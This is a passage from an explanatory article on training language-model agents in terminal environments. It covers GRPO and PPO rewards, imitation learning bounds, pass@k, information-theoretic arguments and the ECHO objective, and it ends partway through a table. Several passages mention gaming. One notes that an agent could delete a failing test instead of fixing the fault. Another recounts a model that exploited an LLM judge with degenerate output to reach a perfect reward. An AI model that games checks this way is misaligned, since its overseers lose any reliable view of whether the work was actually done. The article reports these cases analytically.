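# Training language model agents in reactive environments: does feedback produce new capability?

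## What a reactive environment is and how a language model is trained in one

A reactive environment is a system that executes each action a language model takes and returns the result before the model chooses its next action. A computer terminal is the standard example. The model writes a command, and the machine runs it and adds the resulting text (a file listing, an error message, or a program's output) to the text the model uses to write its next command. Each exchange is called a turn, and the returned text is called an observation.

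In a single-turn setting, the model gives one answer and receives no feedback before the answer is scored. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an OpenAI model that writes Python, and tested it on 164 hand-written problems. Each problem had a short description and several unit tests, which are small programs that check whether a function returns the right values. Codex wrote its function and the tests ran, but Codex did not receive the results. Running the code is not enough to make a setting reactive, because the model must also receive the result while it can still act on it.

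Some researchers argue that an environment's responses give a training signal that single-turn question answering lacks, and that models gain new kinds of abilities from it, perhaps suddenly. Assessing this claim requires knowing how the models are trained, because a common method uses a score at the end of each attempt and never trains the model on the environment's text.

### The term

"Reactive environment" has no fixed meaning in work on language models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses "agentic environments" for much the same thing. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) instead defines a type of agent, the terminal agent, which makes progress mainly by running commands and using their output to guide later ones. The definition expressly excludes one-shot code generation.

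The phrase "reactive environment" has an older technical use in the theory of online learning. *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, by de Farias and Megiddo, describes such an environment as one that "responds to the actions of an agent rather than evolving obliviously". A driver who picks a route each morning has a negligible effect on traffic and only needs to predict it, but an airline that sets fares can move the market, so it faces a problem of control as well as prediction. The phrase also appears in the title of their *Combining expert advice in reactive environments* (2006). *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, by Ryabko and Hutter (2008), applies the same contrast to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It traces the difficulty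 of active learning to traps, which are early mistakes from which no later behaviour can recover. In a terminal, deleting a file that has no copy is a trap of this kind.

Whether current usage descends from this literature is unclear, and the two senses differ slightly. The older sense depends on whether actions change the environment, while the one used here depends on whether the result returns before the next action. In a terminal, both conditions usually hold over a whole attempt, but not for every command. *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) separates read-only actions, which leave the environment unchanged, from write actions, which may alter it. Listing a directory is read-only, yet the listing can change everything the model does afterwards. Most of these environments also do not change while the model composes its next action, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Environment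 Scaling for Interactive Agentic Experience Collection*.

### One small task, turn by turn

In an invented example task, a folder holds a file of orders, a script that should print the average order amount, and one test. According to the task description, the model must fix the script, which crashes, and make it leave out orders that have no amount. The file lists four orders, with amounts of 10, 20, blank and 30, so the script should print 20.

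| Turn | Action | Observation | Files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the files | `orders.csv`, `report.py`, `test_report.py` | No |
| 2 | Run the test | 1 failed; the traceback ends in `ValueError: could not convert string to float: ''` at line 6 of `report.py` | No |
| 3 | Print `report.py` | The script; line 6 converts each amount to a number | No |
| 4 | Edit line 6 so that a blank counts as 0 | No output; exit code 0, meaning that the command ran without error | Yes |
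| 5 | Run the test again | 1 passed | No |

The model then signals that it has finished. The traceback, Python's report of where a program broke, led it to line 6. In the single-turn setting, a model would have had to guess where the error was. But the visible test only checks that the script runs. The script counts the blank as zero, so it divides 60 by four and prints 15.

A verifier then decides whether the finished attempt succeeded. The verifier is a program, usually a set of tests, and here it includes a hidden test that expects 20. The attempt fails and receives a reward of 0. Suppose a second attempt is identical up to turn 4 but then skips the blank row instead. Its last observation is also "1 passed", but its script prints 20, so it receives a reward of 1.

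In both attempts, the model, the verifier and the trainer have access to different information. The model has the task description and whatever the terminal has printed so far, but not the hidden test or the contents of files it never opened. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes terminal output as a "lossy textual projection" of the machine's state. The verifier checks the files as the model left them, regardless of how they got that way. The trainer, which is the program that adjusts the model's weights, receives the full record of each attempt, called a trajectory or rollout, and one number per attempt.

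A harness sits between the model and the machine. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes it as a wrapper that parses the model's output, executes the command and appends the response to the model's context. The paper treats this setup as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard formalism for an agent that acts on a state it can only partly observe.

### From attempts to a score

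Gandhi, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Endless Terminals*, built a deliberately minimal version of the training loop. A language model writes each task description, along with a record of exact file contents and expected results that the agent in training never receives. It then writes the recipe for a container (an isolated, disposable copy of a working system) and tests for the starting and finished states. The pipeline confirms that the tests for the finished state fail before any work begins. OpenAI's o3 model then tries each task 16 times, and the team discards the tasks it never solves, which removes about half of the candidates and leaves 3,255.

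During training, the model issues one command per turn. The harness returns a line showing whether the command succeeded, followed by the command's output. An attempt ends when the model declares itself done, or after 16 turns or about 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The final tests run inside the container, and the attempt earns an outcome reward of 1 if they pass and 0 otherwise. Outcome rewards can also give partial credit. An example in Nous Research's *Environments, Benchmarks & Data Generation* runs the tests in the sandbox that the model used and gives full marks if they pass, or half marks if they fail but the solution file isn't empty.

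The filter keeps only tasks that o3 can solve. A small model trained on them may therefore gain a capability that is new to that model, but another model already had it.

### From scores to weights: GRPO

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. Shao and colleagues introduced it in their 2024 paper on DeepSeekMath, and DeepSeek later applied it at larger scale to its reasoning model R1, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts. The model makes several attempts at one task. Attempt i, with reward rᵢ, then receives an advantage, in the form that Li and colleagues give:

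Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + δ)

Here μ is the mean reward of the group, σ its standard deviation, and δ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Take eight attempts at the orders task, of which two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success receives (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure receives (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Dividing by seven instead of eight in the variance would give +1.62 and −0.54; conventions differ.)

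The trainer then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failed ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule restrains each update by removing the incentive to push the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one past set limits. Gandhi and colleagues use PPO, an older relative of GRPO, and set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28.

The update applies only to the tokens the model wrote. The traceback is in the context and affects what the model writes next, but the trainer never adjusts the model to make the traceback more or less likely. Every action in an attempt also receives the same advantage. In the failed attempt above, opening the right file at turn 3 was sensible, but the trainer discourages it as much as the faulty edit at turn 4. The trainer can separate good actions from bad ones only by comparing many attempts, because good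 actions appear more often in attempts that succeed.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward is 0, the mean is 0, and every advantage is 0 divided by δ, which is 0. The trainer multiplies each token's contribution by this advantage, so the rewards do not change the policy, even if one attempt came within a character of the answer and another never opened a file. The same happens when all eight succeed, because every reward again equals the mean. Some versions of GRPO add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which can still change the weights but carries no information about the task. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), which trains on mathematics, therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer.

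Groups with no successful attempts are more common on harder tasks. If a model succeeds in one attempt out of four, about 10 per cent of groups of eight attempts contain no success (0.75⁸). If it succeeds in one out of a hundred, about 92 per cent contain none. If its true success rate is zero, every group fails, and sampling more attempts does not help.

PPO only partly avoids the problem. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward, and compares each attempt's actual reward with that prediction. A single failed attempt can therefore still provide a training signal if the critic predicted success. But on a task that the model never solves, an accurate critic predicts a reward of zero, so the signal disappears again.

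### Learning from demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce recorded demonstrations. In agent training, these usually come from a stronger model, the teacher. The student learns to assign a higher probability to each token of the teacher's actions. Gandhi and colleagues trained three models with reinforcement learning, one of which, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, had already been fine-tuned on about 15,000 trajectories from a larger model, GLM-4.6. After reinforcement learning, it performed better than the other two, and they regard the two methods as complementary.

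SFT doesn't need the student to succeed, so it works where GRPO is stuck at a zero success rate. But Gandhi and colleagues note that the student is limited by the teacher's ability. The blog post *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* adds that a static dataset holds one trajectory and omits the consequences of other actions. For instance, a demonstration in which the teacher skips the blank row doesn't show what would have happened if the teacher had counted it as zero.

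### Three uses of feedback

The word "feedback" covers several things in this literature, and much disagreement about whether models learn from it comes from mixing them up.

Feedback can serve as context. The traceback enters the model's input and changes its next command, but not its weights. *Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) uses only a frozen model. The model loses any gain from this feedback when the attempt ends, unless someone stores the record and supplies it again later.

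Feedback can also serve as reward. Training then uses the verifier's score to update the weights, and the observations affect the update only through the actions that followed them. The signal is sparse, since an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens receives a single number.

Finally, the model can learn to predict the text of the observations. For example, training can raise the probability that the model assigns to the actual traceback, given the command that runs the test. This signal is dense because the model can learn from every observation, even when all eight attempts fail. Shrivastava and colleagues add such a term to GRPO, and Darwiche Domingues, Avalos and colleagues (2025) had earlier taught tool-using models to predict the state that their actions would produce. Whether the extra signal improves performance has to be tested by experiment.

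### From ReAct to terminal agents

In 2022 Yao and colleagues proposed ReAct, a format in which the model writes a line of reasoning and then an action, and receives an observation in its context before it reasons again. This is still the usual format in papers from the autumn of 2026. In 2023 InterCode applied the same loop to programming, and WebArena applied it to web browsing. In 2024 SWE-agent introduced commands designed for a model to search and edit a code repository. That same year, SWE-Gym assembled 2,438 Python tasks with executable tests for use in training, whereas most earlier collections had been used only for evaluation.

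Reward-based training over many turns took longer. In April 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) still described it as underexplored when they presented RAGEN, a system for training agents on whole trajectories. By then terminal agents were already on the market. Anthropic had announced Claude Code, a command-line agent that reads and edits code and runs tests, in February 2025. The essay *Out of the browser* (2026) argues that the interface had changed far more than the model behind it. Goedecke, in *What have we learned about building agentic AI tools?*, says such agents really arrived in the middle of 2025 and credits much of the improvement to better models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-Codex, though he also credits better harnesses. The two accounts are partly compatible. An agent can improve because its model learned something or because someone rewrote the code around the model, and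 a product's record alone is rarely enough to distinguish the two causes.

The separation became even harder in 2026. In August, Willison (2026) quoted Meta's announcement that it had trained its model Muse Spark 1.2 together with its coding agent, Muse Code, and had widened the range of training environments.

### Counting what a model can solve

Claims about new capability need a measure of what a model could do beforehand. A single success rate will not serve, because a model that fails a task nine times in ten can still solve it. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. Chen and colleagues estimate it by making n attempts, with n at least as large as k, counting the c successes, and computing

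pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. For the group above, with n = 8, c = 2 and k = 4, there are 70 ways to choose four attempts, and 15 of them contain only failures. So pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79, while pass@1 is 0.25. The more obvious formula, 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴, gives 0.68, and Chen and colleagues show that it is biased.

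Scores can differ widely between small and large k. Codex solved 28.8 per cent of its problems with one sample each and 70.2 per cent with 100, using the same weights. The higher figure depends on someone picking out the sample that works, so it measures what the model can produce and overstates what a user would get. Chen and colleagues also found that more random sampling raised pass@100 and lowered pass@1.

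For agents, k is the number of attempts, each starting from the original state. A variant, pass@(k,T), also limits each attempt to T turns.

### Three meanings of "new"

With pass@k in hand, "qualitatively new" splits into claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that training expands a model's capability boundary, the set of tasks it can solve at least once in many attempts. A rise in pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, does not show this, since training may only have made rare successes common. Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, can show it only if k is large. Shrivastava and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter model five attempts at each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of realistic command-line work. The model solved four tasks (4.5 per cent) at least once before GRPO and eight (9.0 per cent) after. But a model that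 solves a task 5 per cent of the time will fail five attempts in a row in 77 per cent of cases, so the additional tasks may already have been within its capability boundary before training.

A claim that learning was sudden is about the shape of the training curve. In a grokking-like transition, success stays near zero for a long stretch and then rises abruptly. This can happen without the boundary moving. If a model's success rate on a task is one in a hundred, all eight attempts fail in 92 per cent of groups of eight, and those groups give GRPO no learning signal. Progress may therefore be imperceptible until a few successes have raised the rate, after which informative groups become frequent and learning speeds up. The curve would show a sudden jump even though the base model (the model before this training) could already solve the task.

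The remaining sense, transfer, is improvement on kinds of tasks that were not in the training set. How much transfer is measured depends heavily on the choice of test. One 7-billion-parameter model that Gandhi and colleagues trained improved from 10.7 to 53.3 per cent on held-out tasks from the pipeline that had produced its training tasks, but only from 2.2 to 3.4 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Some of that difference arises because Terminal-Bench 2.0 is harder. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far stronger model with a more elaborate harness and a limit of 200 turns, scored only 42.8 per cent on it, so a small model could have learned something general about terminals and still improved little on this benchmark.

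## Theoretical arguments for learning from an environment's responses

The most prominent case for learning from an environment is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an essay by the reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton (2025). They argue that strong models have nearly exhausted the human-written data that could still improve them, and that imitating people could never yield knowledge that people lack. They want agents to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment, because such data can keep improving as the agent does, whereas any fixed method of producing synthetic data soon falls behind. They predict that "incredible new capabilities will arise" once this approach reaches its potential.

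Silver and Sutton call actions and observations "grounded" when they connect the agent to an environment and not only to a conversation with a person, as when it runs code and reads the output. A reward is grounded when it measures what an action led to. A person can give a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake made from an assistant's recipe and reporting how it tasted. An expert who scores the recipe on paper gives what they call a prejudgement. They claim that prejudgement limits performance because the agent can't discover a strategy that the rater undervalues.

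One of Silver and Sutton's main examples is AlphaProof, the first program to achieve a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proof system. This is good evidence that a reliable checker lets a system go well beyond its human data. It is weaker evidence for the value of responses during an attempt, since a checker that only accepted or rejected finished proofs would also supply a grounded reward. Terminal training covers only part of Silver and Sutton's proposal. They propose streams of experience that last for months or years, while the agents Gandhi and colleagues trained had 16 turns in a disposable container.

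The essay contains no theorem. Information theory, the study of imitation, causal reasoning and a recent theory of language feedback provide more exact arguments for its conclusion, but each argument supports a narrower claim than the essay makes.

### Counting bits

A yes-or-no reward carries little information. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

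bits. The maximum is one bit, when success and failure are equally likely. Shrivastava and colleagues report that often fewer than 15 per cent of their 8-billion-parameter model's training attempts succeeded, which gives at most 0.61 bits per attempt. At a success rate of 1 per cent the figure is 0.08. At zero it is zero, which matches the case in which eight failures out of eight leave GRPO with nothing to learn.

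The terminal returns far more text than that. Before training, the same model had a cross-entropy of 0.29 per token of terminal output, on attempts that a larger model had made at held-out tasks. Cross-entropy is the average surprise: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The unit is presumably the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits. With a full 16 turns and an assumed 200 tokens of output per turn, one attempt yields

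16 × 200 × 0.29 = 928 nats ≈ 1,300 bits,

or roughly 2,000 times as much as the reward.

But cross-entropy counts every surprise equally. A long directory listing is full of unpredictable dates and file sizes that don't affect what the agent should do next. The useful information is limited by the number of plausible commands. If the agent has four at some turn, picking the best one takes at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, however much the terminal prints. Sixteen such choices take at most 32 bits, about 2 per cent of the 1,300. Four is arbitrary, but 16 plausible commands per turn would only double the total.

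Thirty-two bits is still about 50 times what the reward provides, so the argument still holds, though less strongly. But some of those bits help only with the current task. For example, the agent can use the name of this folder's script, `report.py`, from its context without any change to its weights. Training benefits from patterns that recur across tasks, such as Python tracebacks naming the error at the end.

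The 0.61-bit figure limits what the verdict adds to the rest of the record, but not what training with outcome reward can put into the weights. Suppose the agent opens a manual page, finds an option it would never have thought of, adds it to its command and passes the tests. Training then makes the whole command more probable, including the new option. A reward of at most one bit has selected text that holds many bits from outside the model. This does not happen in the single-turn setting, where the model composes its answer using only its weights and the task description. The selection effect is probably the best version of the information argument, because it applies to ordinary GRPO and needs no training on the observations themselves.

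In Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, criticised outcome reward as "sucking supervision through a straw". One number covers the whole attempt, so a success reinforces its wrong turns too, whereas a person who had solved the problem would work out which parts had gone well. Karpathy still rates reinforcement learning above imitation alone, because it can find solutions that a human might never come up with. His example is a mathematics problem with the answer at the back of the book, but a single reward for a task in a terminal gives just as little information about which steps helped. His criticism therefore applies to outcome reward in general and does not by itself favour reactive environments.

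### Copying an expert

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of sparse feedback because every token of the teacher's actions is a training target. The standard objection is that the student's first mistake can lead it into situations that the teacher's examples don't cover.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell about a student trained on an expert's demonstrations. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and the student departs from the expert's choice with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. The student's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. At each of the T steps, the student has a chance ε of leaving the expert's path. After that, it faces situations the demonstrations never covered and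 may err at every remaining step, of which there are up to T.

If mistakes did not spread like this, the excess would be only Tε. With an error rate of 1 per cent, T²ε is 2.56 and Tε is 0.16 over 16 steps. Over 100 steps they are 100 and 1, and a bound of 100 mistakes in 100 steps guarantees nothing. Some problems do show this squared growth, so the term is not just the result of a loose proof. In the orders task, a teacher that never mistypes leaves no record of what to do after a syntax error.

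As a remedy, Ross and colleagues propose DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The student first trains on expert demonstrations, then attempts the task itself. The expert labels each situation the student reached with the action the expert would have taken. The trainer adds these labels to the dataset, retrains the student on all of it, and repeats the cycle. With enough rounds, the excess cost is at most about uTε, where ε is the error rate in situations that successive students reached, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

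The bound is linear in T only if mistakes are recoverable. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is a small constant, but in the worst case u grows with T and DAgger's guarantee is no better than that of plain imitation. Both cases occur in a terminal, where one command can reverse a bad edit but no expert can restore a deleted file that had no copy. In DAgger, the environment only supplies the situations, while the corrections come from an expert who must be available throughout training. An agent that learns by GRPO has no such expert, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

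*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reopened the question. Behaviour cloning is plain imitation of recorded demonstrations. The older analysis counted the steps at which student and expert disagree. The paper instead analysed the logarithmic loss, which is also used in supervised fine-tuning of language models and grows as the student assigns less probability to the expert's action. Summed over a demonstration, this loss measures the probability the student assigns to the expert's whole sequence of actions. A small loss therefore limits how far the student's behaviour can differ from the expert's over an entire attempt.

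Their main result covers an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation and a student that uses one set of parameters at every step. The student's shortfall in reward is then at most of the order of

R log|Π| / n

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the student could represent, and R is the largest total reward an attempt can earn. If each step can earn up to one point, R equals T and the bound is linear, like DAgger's at its best. If only the final outcome counts, R is 1 and the length of the task drops out altogether. Foster and colleagues also prove that querying the expert during training cannot improve on this without further assumptions about the policies.

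Fine-tuned language models meet some of these conditions. They train on the logarithmic loss, they use the same weights at every turn, and an outcome reward sets R to 1. But a teacher model usually samples its actions, so it may act differently each time it faces the same situation. Foster and colleagues show that, for experts like this, quadratic growth is unavoidable when R can be as large as T, unless something like recoverability holds. Their main analysis also assumes that the student can represent the expert's policy exactly, which is doubtful when an 8-billion-parameter model copies a much larger one.

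In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation worse, and the results for text generation were similar but less clear-cut. Their work undercuts the claim that imitation must break down on long tasks. They still expect interaction to help often in practice, and they suggest exploration and easier representation as reasons. All of these bounds measure the student against the expert, so none could establish that a student will surpass its teacher, which is what Silver and Sutton hope for.

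### Treating a guess as evidence

Demonstrations can also mislead a model when the people who made them knew something that the record omits. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) calls the resulting errors delusions. A model trained to continue sequences treats everything in its context as evidence about the situation, including its own earlier actions. An expert's action is evidence because the expert knew the situation when choosing it, but the model's own action is a guess and provides no such evidence.

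In an invented variant of the orders task, half of all order files separate their columns with commas and half with semicolons. The experts in the training data already knew each file's format, so they typed a command without opening the file, and it matched the format 90 per cent of the time. A model trained on these records starts a new task without that knowledge, so it guesses, and happens to type the semicolon command. Nine out of ten semicolon commands in its training data went with semicolon files, so it continues as though the probability of semicolons were 0.9. The correct probability is still 0.5, because a blind guess provides no evidence about the file.

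Now the terminal prints a warning that appears with 80 per cent of comma files and 20 per cent of semicolon files. By Bayes' rule, the model's probability for semicolons falls to

0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) ≈ 0.69

whereas a reasoner that disregarded its own guess would arrive at

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.20.

The model keeps its guess even though the warning is good reason to drop it. In the notation of causal inference, it has computed P(format | action) when the correct quantity is P(format | do(action)). The "do" marks the action as an intervention, made independently of the format, so the second quantity is the original 0.5.

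Acting in the environment during training counters the error. When the model makes its own guesses, half of its commands that assume semicolons run on files that use commas. A model that learns to predict the terminal's output from these attempts therefore learns that its guess is not evidence of which separator the file uses. Outcome reward counters the error too, because attempts fail when the model sticks with a wrong guess. It can also reinforce looking inside the file first, which the experts never demonstrated.

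How much this problem matters for terminal agents depends on who made the demonstrations. It is serious for text from the web, where people type commands after looking at things they never wrote down. It is less serious when a teacher model worked through the same harness and received the same observations as the student will, because the teacher's choices could then depend on little that the record omits, apart from what the teacher already knew. DAgger also breaks the false link between an action and a hidden fact, without needing a reward, by having the expert label histories that the student's own actions produced.

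### When language feedback needs exponentially fewer attempts

A traceback can convey much more than a score, and *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out when the difference matters. In the paper's setting, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives written feedback, but never receives the action's reward. The agent considers a set of hypotheses and discards those that the feedback contradicts. Each hypothesis describes the problem completely enough to determine the reward of every action.

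The central example is a hidden solution with L steps, where each step has N possible values and the reward is 1 only if every step is right. How hard the solution is to find depends on the feedback after each attempt.

| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows as | With L = 10 and N = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | N^L | 9,765,625 |
| Position of the first wrong step | N × L | 50 |
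| Correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 |
| The full solution | Constant | Does not depend on L or N |

An agent that receives only a score rules out a single combination of actions with each failure. If it also learns where its first mistake was, it can find the right action for step 1 within five tries, then do the same for step 2, and so on. If the feedback also includes the correct action, the agent needs about one attempt per step.

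The table shows what Xu and colleagues call the transfer eluder dimension. This is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for each action, two hypotheses fit the feedback on all the earlier actions but disagree about that action's reward. The numbers are therefore orders of magnitude, not exact counts of attempts. Xu and colleagues present an algorithm, HELiX, whose total shortfall in reward over M attempts grows roughly as M^(3/4) times the square root of this dimension, so the average shortfall per attempt shrinks towards zero.

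The guarantee assumes that the agent can determine what reward each hypothesis implies and how well each hypothesis fits a piece of feedback. It also assumes that the feedback is unbiased, meaning that no false hypothesis fits it better on average than the true one. If the feedback is random text, the dimension is infinite. Xu and colleagues prove that language feedback is no harder to learn from than reward whenever the feedback distinguishes between hypotheses that imply different rewards. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this result to justify its method of training models on written critiques as well as scores. But the result is much weaker than the exponential advantage in the example, which requires feedback that locates or repairs the mistake.

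The setting also differs from a terminal. Each action is a complete answer, and no file system carries its effects over to the next action. The learning also takes place in context. Xu and colleagues tested HELiX on Battleship and Minesweeper by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. HELiX collected more reward than a baseline that generated one hypothesis and one action at a time. The theory does not establish whether updating a model's weights would produce the same benefit from the same feedback.

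In practice, it matters whether an agent can interpret its feedback. Karpathy recalls working on agents that operated web pages by keyboard and mouse in Universe, an early OpenAI project. The environment was reactive and its screens held plenty of information, but rewards were too sparse and the networks lacked the representations to use that information. He now thinks the project came far too early, and that such agents have to be built on top of a language model. On this account, the environment's responses become useful only after extensive training on human text.

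### Frequent observations are not frequent verification

A terminal seldom gives feedback that makes the hidden solution easy to find. A traceback resembles feedback on the "position of the first wrong step", but it marks where the program crashed, and many mistakes cause no crash. In the failed attempt at the orders task, the faulty edit caused no error and passed the visible test. All five observations were accurate, but none showed that the attempt would fail.

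The main objection to treating a terminal's output as a dense training signal is that it shows what a command did but doesn't verify that the task is complete, or even closer to completion. An agent that fixes a syntax error has made progress, but it may see a new error message because the script now fails at an import. If the agent instead deletes the failing test, it removes the error without fixing the fault. To tell whether a command helped or hurt, the agent needs an estimate of its chance of success from the current state, which the terminal does not provide.

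Relevant output can also mislead an agent. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) survey methods that improve agents through language. They write that tool output avoids a weakness of self-criticism, where a model's critique shares the blind spots of its answer. But they add that a model can still blame the wrong cause after receiving an accurate trace. In the orders task, the traceback points to line 6 of the script, and the agent must decide whether the fault lies in that line or in the data.

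The gap is narrower for some tasks than for others. If an agent can run a thorough test suite at any time, each run partly verifies its work, and the number of passing tests is a rough measure of progress. How much the tests verify depends on the people or programs that wrote them, and an agent using the same terminal with one weak test can verify almost nothing.

Researchers have tried using another language model to score each step. Karpathy considers this hard to do well, because there is no obvious way to automatically give credit for a partial solution and because the model being trained learns to exploit the judge. In one training run he describes, the reward suddenly jumped to a perfect score because the model's answers had degenerated into strings such as "dhdhdhdh", which the judge rated as fully correct.

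Silver and Sutton answer the worry that rewards might be scarce by noting that the world is full of measurable quantities, such as costs, error rates and exam results. A learned reward function could combine these to suit a user's goal, and the user's feedback could correct it over time. Their proposal still requires someone to decide which measurements count as success, and in terminal training that person is whoever writes the verifier.

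None of these arguments predicts that ability will arrive suddenly. The calculation in bits gives the amount of information per attempt but doesn't show how fast a model learns from it. Foster and colleagues' bound falls smoothly, in proportion to 1/n, as the number of demonstrations n grows. The causal argument identifies a bias but doesn't describe how training removes it. HELiX's guarantee limits the total shortfall over many attempts, which allows either steady improvement or a late jump.

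The score in the hidden-solution example jumps because of the scoring rule. An agent that works out the correct steps one at a time scores 0 until the last step is right, and then it scores 1. Better feedback makes the jump happen earlier but no more sharply, and an average over many tasks at different stages would rise gradually. To predict the shape of a training curve, a theory has to describe how the success rate changes from one update to the next. That change can't be predicted from the amount of text a terminal returns, but theorems about plateaus are attempts to describe it.

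## Experiments on whether terminal output is a usable training signal

In theory, a terminal's output could teach a model far more than one reward per attempt, provided the model can identify which parts matter. Several teams have tested this by keeping the tasks fixed and changing how training uses the output. It can serve as context for the next action, as text to predict, or as evidence about which earlier tokens were wrong. These experiments show whether the output is a usable training signal, but most can't show whether training enables a model to solve tasks it couldn't solve before.

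### Feedback as context

Early work tested whether a model could improve an answer just by reviewing it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two other models criticise and revise their own answers without outside information. After two rounds, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9 to 74.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 75.8 to 41.8 per cent on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test. GPT-4 also got worse on both. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 was more likely to make a correct answer wrong than to fix a wrong one.

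Earlier papers had reported gains from self-correction, but those experiments used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Each question has five options, so a model that learns its first choice was wrong has four left, and two random guesses will find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would therefore raise accuracy to about 87.9 per cent, so most of the gain does not require better reasoning.

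These results are for models from 2023. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the step-by-step reasoning of newer open-weight models. The models, including those with no special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued writing. But self-correction can't supply missing knowledge, as Tayal and colleagues point out. In the orders task, a model that had neither opened the file nor run the test could not discover the blank amount by reviewing its work.

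In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained models to use outside information. The model writes a program for a competitive programming problem, and the harness runs it on a few public tests (typically just one). If a test fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to three programs in total. Hidden tests help determine the reward, and PPO updates the weights. The error messages enter the model's context, but the model is not trained to predict them.

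The team tested Llama 3.1 models on up to three programs per problem, either written independently or revised after feedback. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

| Model | Training | Independent programs | Programs revised after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 11.6 | 10.5 |
| 8B | Single-turn | 9.9 | 10.9 |
| 8B | With feedback | 9.5 | 16.0 |
| 70B | None | 25.9 | 27.5 |
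| 70B | Single-turn | 27.3 | 32.9 |
| 70B | With feedback | 30.3 | 40.1 |

Before training, feedback made little difference, and the models often returned the same program after an error message. After training with feedback, the 8B model reached 16.0 per cent, while the model trained on single answers reached only 10.9 per cent with the same feedback at test time. The smaller model's independent programs became slightly worse, so it had learned to repair programs but not to write better ones on the first try.

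Gehring and colleagues tested whether the content of the messages mattered by replacing them at test time with errors from an unrelated problem. Pass@1 fell, and it fell further when the model had more turns, but pass@10 barely changed. The trained models were using the true messages to make repairs, but they also gained from trying varied programs. The models still got some real information in this test, because the harness ended an attempt when the program passed the public tests.

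In a separate training run without error messages, the 8B model reached 10.9 per cent instead of 16.0. In that run, the model also had to write three programs in every attempt, even after one had passed, so the missing messages may account for only part of the gap.

By 2026, agents trained in terminals routinely received the terminal's output in their context, as in the loop Gandhi and colleagues built. Newer experiments test whether the output should also be included in the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

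### Training the agent to predict the terminal

In May 2026, Shrivastava and colleagues at Microsoft Research tested the most direct way to do this. Their method, ECHO (Environment Cross-entropy Hybrid Objective), minimises

L = L_GRPO + 0.05 × L_Env

L_GRPO is the usual loss on the tokens the model wrote. L_Env measures how badly the model predicted the terminal's output:

L_Env = −(1/|O|) Σ log p(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

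The sum covers the tokens of terminal output, p is the probability the model gave to the token that appeared, and |O| is the number of observation tokens in the attempt. A token of the traceback adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 if the probability was 0.9.

Masks determine which tokens count towards each loss.

| Text in the record of an attempt | Counts in L_GRPO | Counts in L_Env |
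|---|---|---|
| Task description | No | No |
| The model's reasoning and its command to run the test | Yes | No |
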